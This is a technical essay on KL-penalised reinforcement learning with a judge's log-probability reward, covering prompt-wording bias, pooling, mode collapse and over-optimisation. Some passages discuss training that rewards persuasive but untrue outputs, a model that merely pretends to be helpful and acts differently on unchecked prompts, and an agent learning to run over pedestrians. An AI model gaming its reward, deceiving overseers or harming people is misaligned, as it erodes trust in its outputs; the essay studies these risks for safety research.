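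When "yes" and "no" were interpreted by a fixed rule, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't that wrong?", compared with 3% for plain questions. A "yes" to "Isn't this acceptable?" may therefore mean either "this is acceptable" or "this isn't acceptable", so a developer who rewards "yes" may condition on the wrong event.

### A measured bias in the running example

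For Gemini 3 Flash, Huang's fitted model gives a shift of 1.2 in log-odds towards "no" and 0.4 towards whichever answer comes first. The table applies these shifts to the running example, assuming they are additive and an unbiased judge would give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When the question is "Is this unacceptable?", the reward is the log-probability of "no".

| Question and order of answers | Shift in log-odds | Probability of acceptance for A, B, C | Target at β = 1 |
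|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Acceptable? Yes/No | −0.8 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.80 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.40 |
| Acceptable? No/Yes | −1.6 | 0.02, 0.17, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.39, 0.50 |
| Unacceptable? Yes/No | +0.8 | 0.20, 0.69, 0.95 | 0.28, 0.49, 0.23 |
| Unacceptable? No/Yes | +1.6 | 0.35, 0.83, 0.98 | 0.38, 0.45, 0.17 |

Swapping the order of the answers to "Is this acceptable?" raises C's share from 40% to 50%. Across all four forms, C's share ranges from 17% to 50%, although the event being judged is the same. At β = 0.1, C gets almost all of the probability under both "acceptable" forms, but 89% and 63% under the two "unacceptable" ones. The differences vanish only as β approaches zero, because a uniform shift in log-odds doesn't change the ranking. In that limit, only errors that vary between outputs can change which output ranks first.

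The conversion is rough. Huang's data come from moral dilemmas, and this model was close to undecided on only three of them. The rest reveal little about the size of the shifts, which could be larger or smaller for a judge of written answers.

### Pooling several wordings

A developer can ask the judge the same question in several ways and combine the results:

- Averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm conditions the base model on a "yes" to a randomly chosen wording.
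- Averaging the log-probabilities uses the geometric mean of the probabilities as the likelihood. One very low probability can then nearly veto an output.
- Adding the log-probabilities conditions on a "yes" to every wording, if the judge answers each one separately.

If each reward is the log-probability of the verdict under one randomly chosen wording, training leads to the second target, not the first. The same happens when each reward uses a single sampled reasoning chain.

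In the table below, two wordings give the usual verdict probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a third either gives the same probabilities or has one error. Each cell shows the target for A, B and C at β = 1.

| Pooling method | Third wording agrees | Third gives B 0.01 | Third gives A 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.24, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.20 |
| Average log-probability | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.31, 0.21, 0.47 | 0.34, 0.41, 0.25 |
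| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.01, 0.34, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.05, 0.32, 0.63 |

Averaging probabilities limits how much a mistaken rejection lowers B's share, but it lets a mistaken approval more than double A's share. Averaging log-probabilities limits the effect of a mistaken approval but not of a mistaken rejection. If the third wording gave B a probability of one in a million, B's share would fall to about 1% with the average log-probability and stay at 40% with the average probability. Summing the log-probabilities keeps A's share low in every column, mainly because it makes the posterior much sharper.

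Pooling reduces wording error only if the errors differ between wordings. If the errors of k wordings each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, their mean has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. The next table gives the average error per wording in the target for five wordings, with σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ignoring the ceiling on the reward. For a single wording, the figure is 2.5.

| Errors in the five wordings | Average log-probability | Sum of log-probabilities |
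|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Identical | 2.5 | 12.5 |

If every wording makes the same error in the log-probability, both kinds of average leave the error unchanged, while the sum multiplies it by the number of wordings before the division by β. For example, if all five wordings doubled A's verdict probability, A's weight at β = 1 would be twice what it should be with either average and 32 times what it should be with the sum.

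Subasic and colleagues report that combining verdicts from several wordings made the result much more stable. A selective version achieved 86% of the full version's gain at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times. But stable verdicts can still be wrong, because wordings that share an error also agree. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn about the same problem in panels of different judges. On one set of human preferences, the majority vote of a 17-judge panel was wrong 34% of the time. Several wordings given to one judge probably share even more errors, since the same model answers them all.

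Pooling works best when the developer knows the direction of each wording's bias and chooses wordings with opposing biases. In the Gemini example, averaging the log-odds of acceptance over the four biased forms cancels the shifts exactly, and converting back gives acceptance probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging the log-probabilities comes close, giving a target of 21% A, 47% B and 32% C. Averaging the probabilities gives 28% A, 46% B and 26% C.

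The models that Jang and colleagues tested, however, ranked answers less accurately when asked whether an answer was incorrect. Reversing the question may therefore cancel a bias that is the same for every output but add errors that vary between outputs. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" avoids that risk but cancels only the effect of position.

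## Whether training reaches the target distribution

The targets in the previous sections are exact optima. A real training run makes a limited number of parameter updates, using a limited number of sampled outputs, so the trained model can miss the target even if the judge is perfect.

### Missing parts of the target

Maximising the penalised objective means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which is an average over the trained model's outputs, so outputs that the model never writes don't enter it. If the model omits outputs that make up a fraction m of the target and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − m). In the running example, dropping A from the posterior gives a divergence of 0.22, and always answering B gives 0.69. The opposite divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over outputs from the target and is infinite in both cases.

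*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves a related result for a target made of separate clusters. A model that can represent only one cluster minimises KL(π ‖ π*) by choosing the largest, with no further penalty for omitting the others. This behaviour is called mode-seeking.

The objective also multiplies the divergence by β. At β = 0.02, omitting half of the target reduces the objective by only 0.014, the same as lowering every verdict probability by 1.4%.

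None of this changes the optimum. A network that can represent the target and trains for long enough still does best by covering all of it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert points out that the usual prediction of collapse assumes a policy with a single peak, while a language model's distribution can have many.

The danger is greater when the network can't represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then pushes training towards a few acceptable outputs, though it presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction. Suppose a network can reach only two policies. The first writes varied answers, 97% of them acceptable, at a KL divergence of 2 from the base model. The second always writes the same acceptable answer, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model, so its divergence is 9.2. If acceptable answers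 earn 1 and others earn 0, the second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.004. If the reward is instead the log-probability of the verdict, and that probability is 1 for acceptable answers and 0.001 for others, the threshold rises to about 0.029.

Low variety can also be a property of the target itself. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on the optimal share of the best strategy for solving a problem:

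q / [q + (1 − q) exp(−Δ/β)],

where q is the strategy's base probability and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. Applied to C in the running example at β = 0.1, the formula gives at least 97.5%. A developer who sees a model give almost nothing but C at that β has no evidence of a training failure.

Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) instead would force the model to cover the whole target, but it requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this sampling intractable, and notes that even FlowRL, which is designed to match a target distribution, minimises the mode-seeking divergence for this reason. Sampling is easier when conditioning on one verdict, because rejection sampling gives exact samples if the acceptance rate is high enough. Ordinary fine-tuning on those samples then minimises KL(π* ‖ π).

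### Learning from the model's own samples

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, samples outputs from the current model and changes each output's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. An output that is never sampled gets no direct update.

Suppose that acceptable answers to a prompt have a total base probability of 1 in 10,000 and a verdict probability of 0.9, and that all other answers have a verdict probability of 0.0001. Acceptable answers then make up 47% of the target distribution at β = 1. If the developer samples 800 answers to this prompt from a model that is still close to the base model, there is a 92% chance that none is acceptable. The model would then have to learn to write such answers by training on other prompts where they are more common.

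Taking the logarithm makes the reward noisier. Suppose that 99% of the model's outputs have a verdict probability of 0.9 and the other 1% have a probability of one in a million. The standard deviation of the reward is then 1.36 for the log-probability and 0.09 for the raw probability, while raising a verdict probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.1 to either reward. If outputs are sampled in groups of eight, about 92% of groups contain no output with the very low score. In the rest, a single rejected output dominates the update, which makes that output less likely but gives little information about which of the others is best.

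### Training choices that change the target

Developers often modify the objective to make training faster or more stable. The table shows how some common changes affect the exact optimum in the running example, with β = 1 wherever a penalty remains.

| Training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability reward with the usual KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rewards below −1 raised to −1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
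| KL penalty in the opposite direction | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Rewards divided by their standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| No KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Clipping the reward at −1 treats every verdict probability below 0.37 as 0.37, which more than doubles A's share. Clipping it at −5 instead would change nothing here and would still reduce the noise from extreme rejections.

Penalising KL(π0 ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π0) replaces the exponential in the formula for the target with a different function, so the target is no longer a Bayesian posterior. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π0), worked better, and the paper suggests that KL(π0 ‖ π) kept the model's outputs more random than is useful for mathematics.

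The fourth row comes from GRPO, which in its usual form samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the KL penalty is a separate term, this division multiplies the effective β for each prompt by that standard deviation. When a prompt has two equally common answers, their rewards are always two standard deviations apart. With a nominal β of 1, the initial target therefore makes the better answer e², or 7.4, times as likely as the other, whether the verdict probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95 or 0.001 and 0.9. Conditioning would make it 1.06 times as likely in the first case and 900 times as likely in the second.

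The effective β also changes during training. In the running example, the standard deviation starts at 0.88 and shrinks as the model concentrates on answers with similar scores. With large groups, training settles only when the effective β has fallen to about 0.25, which gives the shares in the table. If the developer subtracts the penalty from each reward before dividing by the standard deviation, the division scales both by the same factor and the original target doesn't change.

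### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipe for the language model GLM-5 removes it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. But one widely used open training library has a default β of 0.05, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* builds its method around a penalty.

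Newer recipes often limit how far the model can move from the version that generated the current samples. This stabilizes each update but doesn't keep the final model near the base model, so it doesn't supply a prior.

Without a penalty, the objective doesn't condition the base model on anything. The base model can still influence the result, because training starts there. Under the idealised learning dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to their difference in reward. With the log-probability reward, the model after a training time t, in suitable units, is therefore

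π_t(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) p(yes | x, y)^t.

An idealised run reaches the posterior at t = 1 and then moves past it. Stopping at time t has the same effect as a KL coefficient of 1/t, but the objective does not specify when to stop. Real networks follow this path only roughly, because an update to one output also changes others.

The same paper proposes dividing each output's contribution by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the reward. If the reward were the verdict probability rather than its logarithm, the running example would end at 7% A, 33% B and 60% C. This is the posterior for a prior in which all answers are equally likely. For real text, such a prior would put most of its probability on gibberish, since most strings of tokens are meaningless.

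Lambert also cites evidence that training on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the base model even without a penalty. He argues that developers can relax the penalty when rewards are verifiable, such as checks against a known answer, because these are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. That argument is weaker for a judge's verdict, which is an opinion that isn't checked against a known answer.

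### Measuring the distance to the target

At β = 1, the derivation gives a direct measure of how far a model is from the posterior:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − [expected reward − KL(π ‖ π0)].

The developer can estimate Z from the base model's acceptance rate and the bracketed quantity from the trained model's own outputs. If the trained model gives 62.5% B and 37.5% C, the bracket equals −1.427. Since log Z = log 0.30 = −1.204, the distance is 0.223, which results from dropping A. The estimate of Z has to come from outside the trained model because the reward minus log(π/π0) is −1.427 for both B and C, so the trained model's samples are consistent with one another and don't show that A is missing.

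Estimating the opposite divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), also requires samples from the target, and both divergences require log Z. When acceptance is rare, Zhao and colleagues estimate log Z from below and above. For the lower estimate, they draw K texts from some sampler, weight each text by its base probability times its likelihood, divided by its probability under the sampler, and take the logarithm of the average weight. This estimate is too low on average. The upper estimate includes one exact sample from the target among the K texts, which makes it too high on average. Both estimates approach log Z as K grows.

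Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the copy-and-drop method described earlier, tightens the bounds. Its "twists" are the helper function's estimates. In one test, the target contained only stories that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, but with trained twists the bounds nearly met after far fewer draws.

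They then measured how closely several methods approached three targets. Two have exactly the form of a base model conditioned on a classifier's judgment, with β = 1. One multiplies the probabilities of a small story-writing model by the probability that the story is toxic. The other multiplies the probabilities of GPT-2 Medium, for texts beginning "I bought this", by the probability that the text is a one-star review. The third target conditions 15 tokens of a story on the 10 tokens that follow.

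PPO minimises KL(π ‖ π*), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(π* ‖ π). Contrastive twist learning trains the helper function, which adjusts the base model's choice of each token. Each cell gives KL(π ‖ π*) first and KL(π* ‖ π) second.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
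| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO came closest of the three methods to the target by the divergence it minimises but was furthest by the other divergence, as expected if it misses parts of the target. On reviews, PPO was behind on both divergences, although its results varied a lot between runs. DPG did best at filling in text, where exact samples from the target were available for training.

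None of the methods reached a target exactly. PPO's KL(π ‖ π*) on the toxic-story target was 0.98, the same as for a model that covered only 38% of the target's probability mass, in the right proportions. The models were small and wrote short texts, so the measurements don't show how close a large model gets after training on a prompted judge's verdicts.

### Searching for rare bad outputs

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses a sampling problem. As a model improves, it produces bad outputs less often, so training has fewer chances to lower their probability. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce outputs that are low in reward and fairly likely under the main model. It then lowers the main model's probability of those outputs, alongside ordinary reinforcement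 learning. RePULSe trains the second model by minimising the mode-covering divergence, so that it finds as many kinds of failure as possible.

In a toy test, outputs were only two tokens long, so the total probability of a list of bad words could be calculated exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward.

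Larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts. They measured each method's rate of very low-reward outputs and its average reward minus the KL penalty, which, as in the formula above, measures closeness to the optimum. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two than standard methods, even though it made half as many updates to the main model to compensate for its extra sampling. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, it fell well behind baselines that made twice as many passes over the data.

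The extra updates also change the target. RePULSe uses a second model to find low-reward outputs, which it samples from the main model's probabilities weighted by an exponential of the negative reward. With a log-probability reward and a coefficient of 1 in the exponent, this divides each output's probability by its verdict probability. If the main model had already reached the posterior, this would restore the base model's distribution. The second model would then sample ordinary base-model outputs, and training would push the main model away from them. The result therefore isn't the conditioned model, though a developer may want the extra safety.

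### Sampling the posterior without training

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approach the posterior for one prompt at a time without changing the model. Their method, QAlign, works as follows:

1. Draw an answer from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it and have the base model rewrite everything from there on.
3. Replace the old answer with the new one with probability exp[(r_new − r_old)/β] × (old length / new length), or 1 if that is smaller.
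4. Repeat from the second step, keeping a record of the current answer each time.

With the log-probability reward and β = 1, the exponential is the ratio of the two verdict probabilities. If the lengths are equal, a move from B to C always succeeds, while a move from C to B succeeds 56% of the time. The record of answers converges to the posterior as the number of steps grows, but convergence can be slow because each new answer keeps the old one's words up to the chosen position.

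Faria and Smith applied the method to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward model trained on the Tülu 3 preference dataset. They generated 1,024 answers per question on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, and usually took the most common answer in the record. Average accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for a majority vote among answers from a version of the model trained on preference pairs, 62.3% for a majority vote among base-model answers, and 53.5% for best-of-n. These scores measure how useful the posterior's most common answer is, but don't test how closely the samples match the posterior.

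Best-of-n became less accurate beyond a certain number of samples, while QAlign kept improving. Extra computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target distribution. In best-of-n, more samples change the target itself, because they act like a smaller KL coefficient β. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the equivalent β under Faria and Smith's approximation is 0.62 standard deviations of the reward for 16 samples and 0.28 for 4,096.

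Hwang and colleagues also make approximations when sampling for AI agents. Their helper model learns the expected future reward, whereas exact sampling requires the logarithm of the expected exponential reward. They can also keep only the best of the resulting attempts, a selection step that isn't part of sampling from the posterior.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the judge's score but lowers the quality of the outputs. It happens because training finds outputs that were rare under the base model and that the judge wrongly accepts.

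The exact posterior at β = 1 limits how common such outputs can become, because conditioning multiplies each output's probability by at most 1/Z. Suppose the running example also has an unacceptable output E, with a base probability of one in a million and a verdict probability of 0.999.

| β | E's share of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.005 | 99.99% |

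E has only a small advantage over C in a single verdict, 0.999 to 0.9, but raising that ratio to the power of 200 outweighs C's base probability, which is 100,000 times higher. Without a penalty, E is the optimum, and the model fails to reach it only if training is limited or E isn't sampled.

The protection at β = 1 depends on the acceptance rate Z. If Z were 1 in 100,000 instead of 0.3, E could make up as much as a tenth of the posterior. The protection also applies only to the exact target, so a training run that overshoots it can give rare outputs a larger share.

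### Accuracy among the highest-scoring outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse which of a judge's errors do the most damage. They assume that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the base model's outputs, and that the judge's scores have the same spread but may put some outputs in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, the errors don't affect how far training moves the model from the base model. The trained model's average quality is the weighted average of true quality over the base model's outputs, with each output weighted by exp(u/β), where u is the judge's score.

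The table applies their formula to a judge that reverses the order of either the worst half or the best half of the outputs. The figures are win rates against a random output from the base model.

| β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Errors in either half of the scores do little harm at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 nearly all of the target lies in the top half, so only errors there matter. The log-probability reward behaves similarly. If verdict probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top half holds 75% of the target at β = 1 and 99.95% at β = 0.1.

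The analysis assumes that outputs of equal quality get equal scores, so it does not cover a judge that overrates only polished wrong answers. But because outputs are weighted by the judge's score, such errors are probably most harmful when they give bad outputs scores near the top of the judge's range.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two strong answers and added criteria that separated them. The next table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences between two answers, counting ties as errors. It also shows how often the trained 8-billion-parameter models beat a stronger version of the same model on medical questions.

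| Rubric | Agreement, high-quality pairs | Agreement, low-quality pairs | Wins, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

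Comparing great answers instead of good ones improved agreement on high-quality pairs and led to more wins, though agreement on low-quality pairs fell slightly. But the rubric that led to the most wins wasn't the most accurate on high-quality pairs, so that accuracy can't alone explain the wins. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, the trained models' scores rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last set.

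In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. Models trained on rubrics refined with several diverse pairs declined much later.

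## Whether a conditioned base model is the right goal

At β = 1, exact training can't raise any output's probability by more than a factor of 1/Z. This limits how far the trained model can move from the base model, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular output is good. Researchers disagree about whether staying close to the base model is the right goal or only a safeguard against imperfect rewards.

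### Giving the best output or sampling from a posterior

Korbak also presented the Bayesian result in a 2022 forum post, where he argued that nobody would want a language model to write only the single best output, even if the reward identified it perfectly. One commenter replied that the best action isn't random, so a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs. On this view, the reward should account for diversity. For example, a developer who wants several attempts at a problem can reward an answer for succeeding where earlier attempts failed. Staying close to the base model is then a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from changing too fast for the reward model to stay accurate.

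The running example supports this view when the judge is right. Suppose A, B and C are single answers that each work independently, with probabilities equal to the judge's verdict probabilities. A user who needs one working answer gets it 80% of the time from three draws from the posterior, and 90% of the time from a model that always writes C. Writing each answer once succeeds 95.5% of the time, but the model would learn to do that only if the reward scored the three answers as a set.

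Conditioning also can't add variety that the base model lacks, because it keeps the relative probabilities of answers the judge scores equally. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes low variety to the target distribution itself under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers.

Another commenter defended conditioning by arguing that feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complex answer is true, may never be good enough to maximise. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his forum comments, adds that web text may already contain much of human knowledge, reasoning and values. If so, training only has to adjust the distribution of web text, and the reward model only has to work on similar text. He says a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than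 trust a reward model blindly.

Suppose the judge is right about A and B but wrong about C, which never works. The base model's answers then work 21% of the time and the posterior's 27%, so conditioning still helps a little. A model that maximises the judge's score always writes C, so its answers never work. But if the judge might be right about C, always writing C has a higher average success rate than conditioning unless the chance that the judge is wrong about C exceeds 57%. The choice between conditioning and maximising therefore depends on how likely the judge is to be wrong about the top-scoring output. That chance is higher than for a typical output, because training picks the top scorer from an enormous number of candidates.

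A third commenter expected any method that raises the reward while limiting changes to the model to work in practice. Korbak found this plausible, but noted that most such methods, including early stopping, impose an implicit KL penalty and can still be seen as updating a prior. In *Interactions with other approaches*, the fifth part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues doubt that the formal result extends to implicit penalties, though they suspect the difference matters little in practice. They cite an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which adding an explicit penalty raised the reward from the imperfect reward model at the same KL divergence, but not the true reward.

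### Agents that act over many steps

The derivation assumes that the model writes the whole output. An agent writes only part of its transcript, and a search engine, a user or a computer supplies the rest. A commenter on the forum post argued that such an agent needs an optimal policy, not a distribution over texts. Korbak replied that the difference is mostly philosophical. Someone who wants a decision-maker may value the base distribution only as a means to that end, while someone who wants a conversational source of knowledge may value it for its own sake.

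Conditioning on a whole transcript also conditions on the environment's responses. Suppose a base model answers a question directly half the time and searches for a source the other half. The judge accepts a direct answer with probability 0.3. The search finds a decisive source 10% of the time, in which case the judge always accepts. When the search fails, the judge accepts with probability 0.01. Among accepted transcripts that include a search, the search succeeded in 92%. A model that copies the decision to search will still find a decisive source only 10% of the time.

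Korbak calls the resulting error an optimism bias, because the agent acts as if the best next state will always occur, however improbable it is. He refers readers to Levine's paper, which discusses the problem. KL-penalised training avoids this bias when the environment stays fixed and the penalty covers only the agent's own choices. The table gives the share of searches in each target.

| Target | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
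|---|---|---|
| Tempered conditioning on whole transcripts | 27% | more than 99.9% |
| KL-penalised training on the log-probability reward | 5% | less than 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, conditioning on transcripts selects the search almost every time, even though a search leads to a "yes" only 11% of the time and a direct answer 30%. This happens because a transcript in which the search succeeds would pass ten verdicts in a row, and a direct answer almost never would. KL-penalised training selects the search too rarely, because it averages the log-probability over the environment's responses and the 90% of searches that fail lower that average sharply. At β = 1, it gives the search 5% of the probability, whereas weighting each choice by its real chance of a "yes" would give it 27%. This gap arises because the logarithm is taken before the average, which also causes the bias from sampled reasoning chains.

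A small KL divergence is also weak evidence about what an agent's actions lead to, because it depends on how probable the actions were under the base model and not on how much harm they do. If a base model takes some harmful action 1% of the time, a model that always takes it has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Changes of style that add 0.05 per sentence come to 5 over 100 sentences, which is more. Someone replying to the forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences and keeps a model from writing gibberish.

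### Which conditional the model learns

Hubinger and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictive model under some condition, rather than, say, an agent. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward doesn't determine the condition. A model trained to be helpful might predict what a very helpful AI would write, what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, or just some helpful text, and the judge can answer "yes" in all three cases.

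Some rewards are less ambiguous than others. A reward of 1 for a cat in the camera frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. A reward for images that people find beautiful could lead a model to predict a more beautiful world, images that suit one rater's taste, or a person who wants the rater's approval.

The log-probability reward determines the target distribution over outputs for the training prompts, but the ambiguity matters on other prompts. If the judge accepts imitations of helpful authors and imitations of authors who only pretend to be helpful equally often, conditioning keeps both in the base model's proportions. A pretender might behave differently on a prompt that no judge checks. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so two models could match the target exactly on every training prompt and still differ on an unchecked one.

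Hubinger and colleagues recommend making the condition explicit. A developer would ask a person to estimate the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Where this isn't possible, they suggest at least bounding the reward to limit the size of the update. With an explicit property, the developer knows what the likelihood refers to, but not how the model will behave on new prompts.

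They also consider decision transformers, models that predict the reward before writing the output. A developer can then ask for a moderate reward instead of the highest one. Asking for a reward far above any in the training data is dangerous because the model has no examples to follow.

They take mode collapse as a sign that trained models differ from the ideal conditional distribution, perhaps in more worrying ways too. But they also suggest that some narrowing could be good for safety, which complicates the case for staying close to the base model. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to human text, and much less directly for writing text that no human would write. A base model therefore writes some text of that kind, and conditioning keeps whatever the judge accepts.

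### Filtering and KL-penalised training with a faulty judge

People usually expect filtering to be safer than training when the judge makes mistakes. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, doubted that training is worse. A commenter called davidad objected that human raters prefer impressive but invented answers to "I don't know". He argued that ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other facts, and that a base model preserves some of that correlation. Filtering keeps the correlation, while reinforcement learning breaks it by optimising only for how well reasoned an answer sounds. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once people optimise it.

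Buck answered that training with a KL penalty also reweights the base model's distribution toward answers the overseer likes, so it needn't break correlations any more than best-of-n sampling does. davidad had thought the penalty applied only between successive updates, and said he now felt slightly better about the method, "but not much".

With the log-probability reward and β = 1, rejection sampling and exact training have the same target distribution, even when the judge is wrong. Any difference in safety between them must therefore come from a different reward or β, or from training that doesn't reach the target.

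An example by Erik Jenner, another commenter, shows how missing the target can matter. Suppose approval and quality follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The most approved of 1,000 samples is about 3.2 standard deviations above average in approval and about 1.6 in quality. A change to the model could instead raise approval by 3.2 and leave quality unchanged. The KL penalty discourages this, because raising approval alone produces a divergence of about 7.0, compared with about 5.2 for raising both along the correlation. Exact KL-penalised training would therefore keep the link between approval and quality, but training without a penalty might not.

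A network may also be unable to represent the conditioned distribution. Sam Marks, replying to Buck, described a toy model that mixes three components. The first produces statements that are true and persuasive, the second adds only truth, and the third adds only persuasiveness. Training rewards only persuasiveness and can change only the components' weights. Suppose the weights start equal and the components have average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, with standard deviations of 1.

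| Method | Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 on average | 0.67 |
| Filtering, among outputs at the chosen level | 2 | 1.17 |
| Training without a KL penalty | 2 on average | 0 |

Training puts all the weight on the component that is persuasive but not true. Filtering raises truth as well, though only about one output in 59 reaches the chosen level. Paul Christiano pointed out that this model can't produce the filtered distribution, and that with a KL penalty, only such a limitation could make the results of training and filtering differ. Marks agreed that his model wasn't expressive enough. He also doubted that his example explains the over-optimisation seen in practice, because best-of-n sampling over-optimises too.

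The form of the reward also matters. Another commenter, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If a developer keeps only sentences with rewards above 99, the adversarial one makes up about 1 in 10,000 of them. With KL-penalised training on the raw reward, β has to exceed about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence's probability below half. At that β, training barely favours better ordinary sentences, raising the probability of the best relative to the worst by only 1.4%.

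A log-probability reward can't cause an error that large, because it can't exceed zero. If the million sentences have verdict probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the adversarial one has a probability of 1, its share of the target distribution is 2 in a million at β = 1. At β = 0.01, its share is about 1 in 10,000, the same as with LawrenceC's filter. This limit protects only against mistakes that are rare in the base model.

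Rohin Shah argued that filtering can reach high scores only by picking ever more extreme samples, where score may stop correlating with quality, while training can change how the model produces its outputs. Buck concluded that which method does worse depends on how the overseer's scores relate to true quality. He also cited Gao and co-workers' finding that the relationship between the reward used for selection and a more trusted "gold" reward was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC added that reinforcement learning moved further from the base model to reach the same score. davidad was concerned instead about the gap between a person's quick approval and what a research group with unlimited time would conclude, which he didn't think the experiment measured.

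### Asking an earlier checkpoint for consent

*Consent-Based RL*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that a language model review each recorded attempt before any update, and that training use only the attempts it approves. The proposal assumes that current models are roughly aligned and that reinforcement learning could corrupt them. In its example, a model learning to make fast deliveries happens to run over pedestrians, arrives sooner and gets an update that makes it more likely to do so again.

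The reviewer is a saved checkpoint of the original model, so its standards don't change. Developers can also use later checkpoints to review the same attempt. If the verdicts differ, a person reviews the attempt and investigates what happened in training between those checkpoints.

A commenter described the scheme as ordinary reinforcement learning plus a judge's reward of 0 for approval and minus infinity for refusal. That added reward would amount to hard conditioning on the checkpoint's approval. This describes the ideal result better than the procedure, which skips the update after a refusal. Skipping the update doesn't necessarily make the refused behaviour less likely, whereas a reward of minus infinity would eliminate it.

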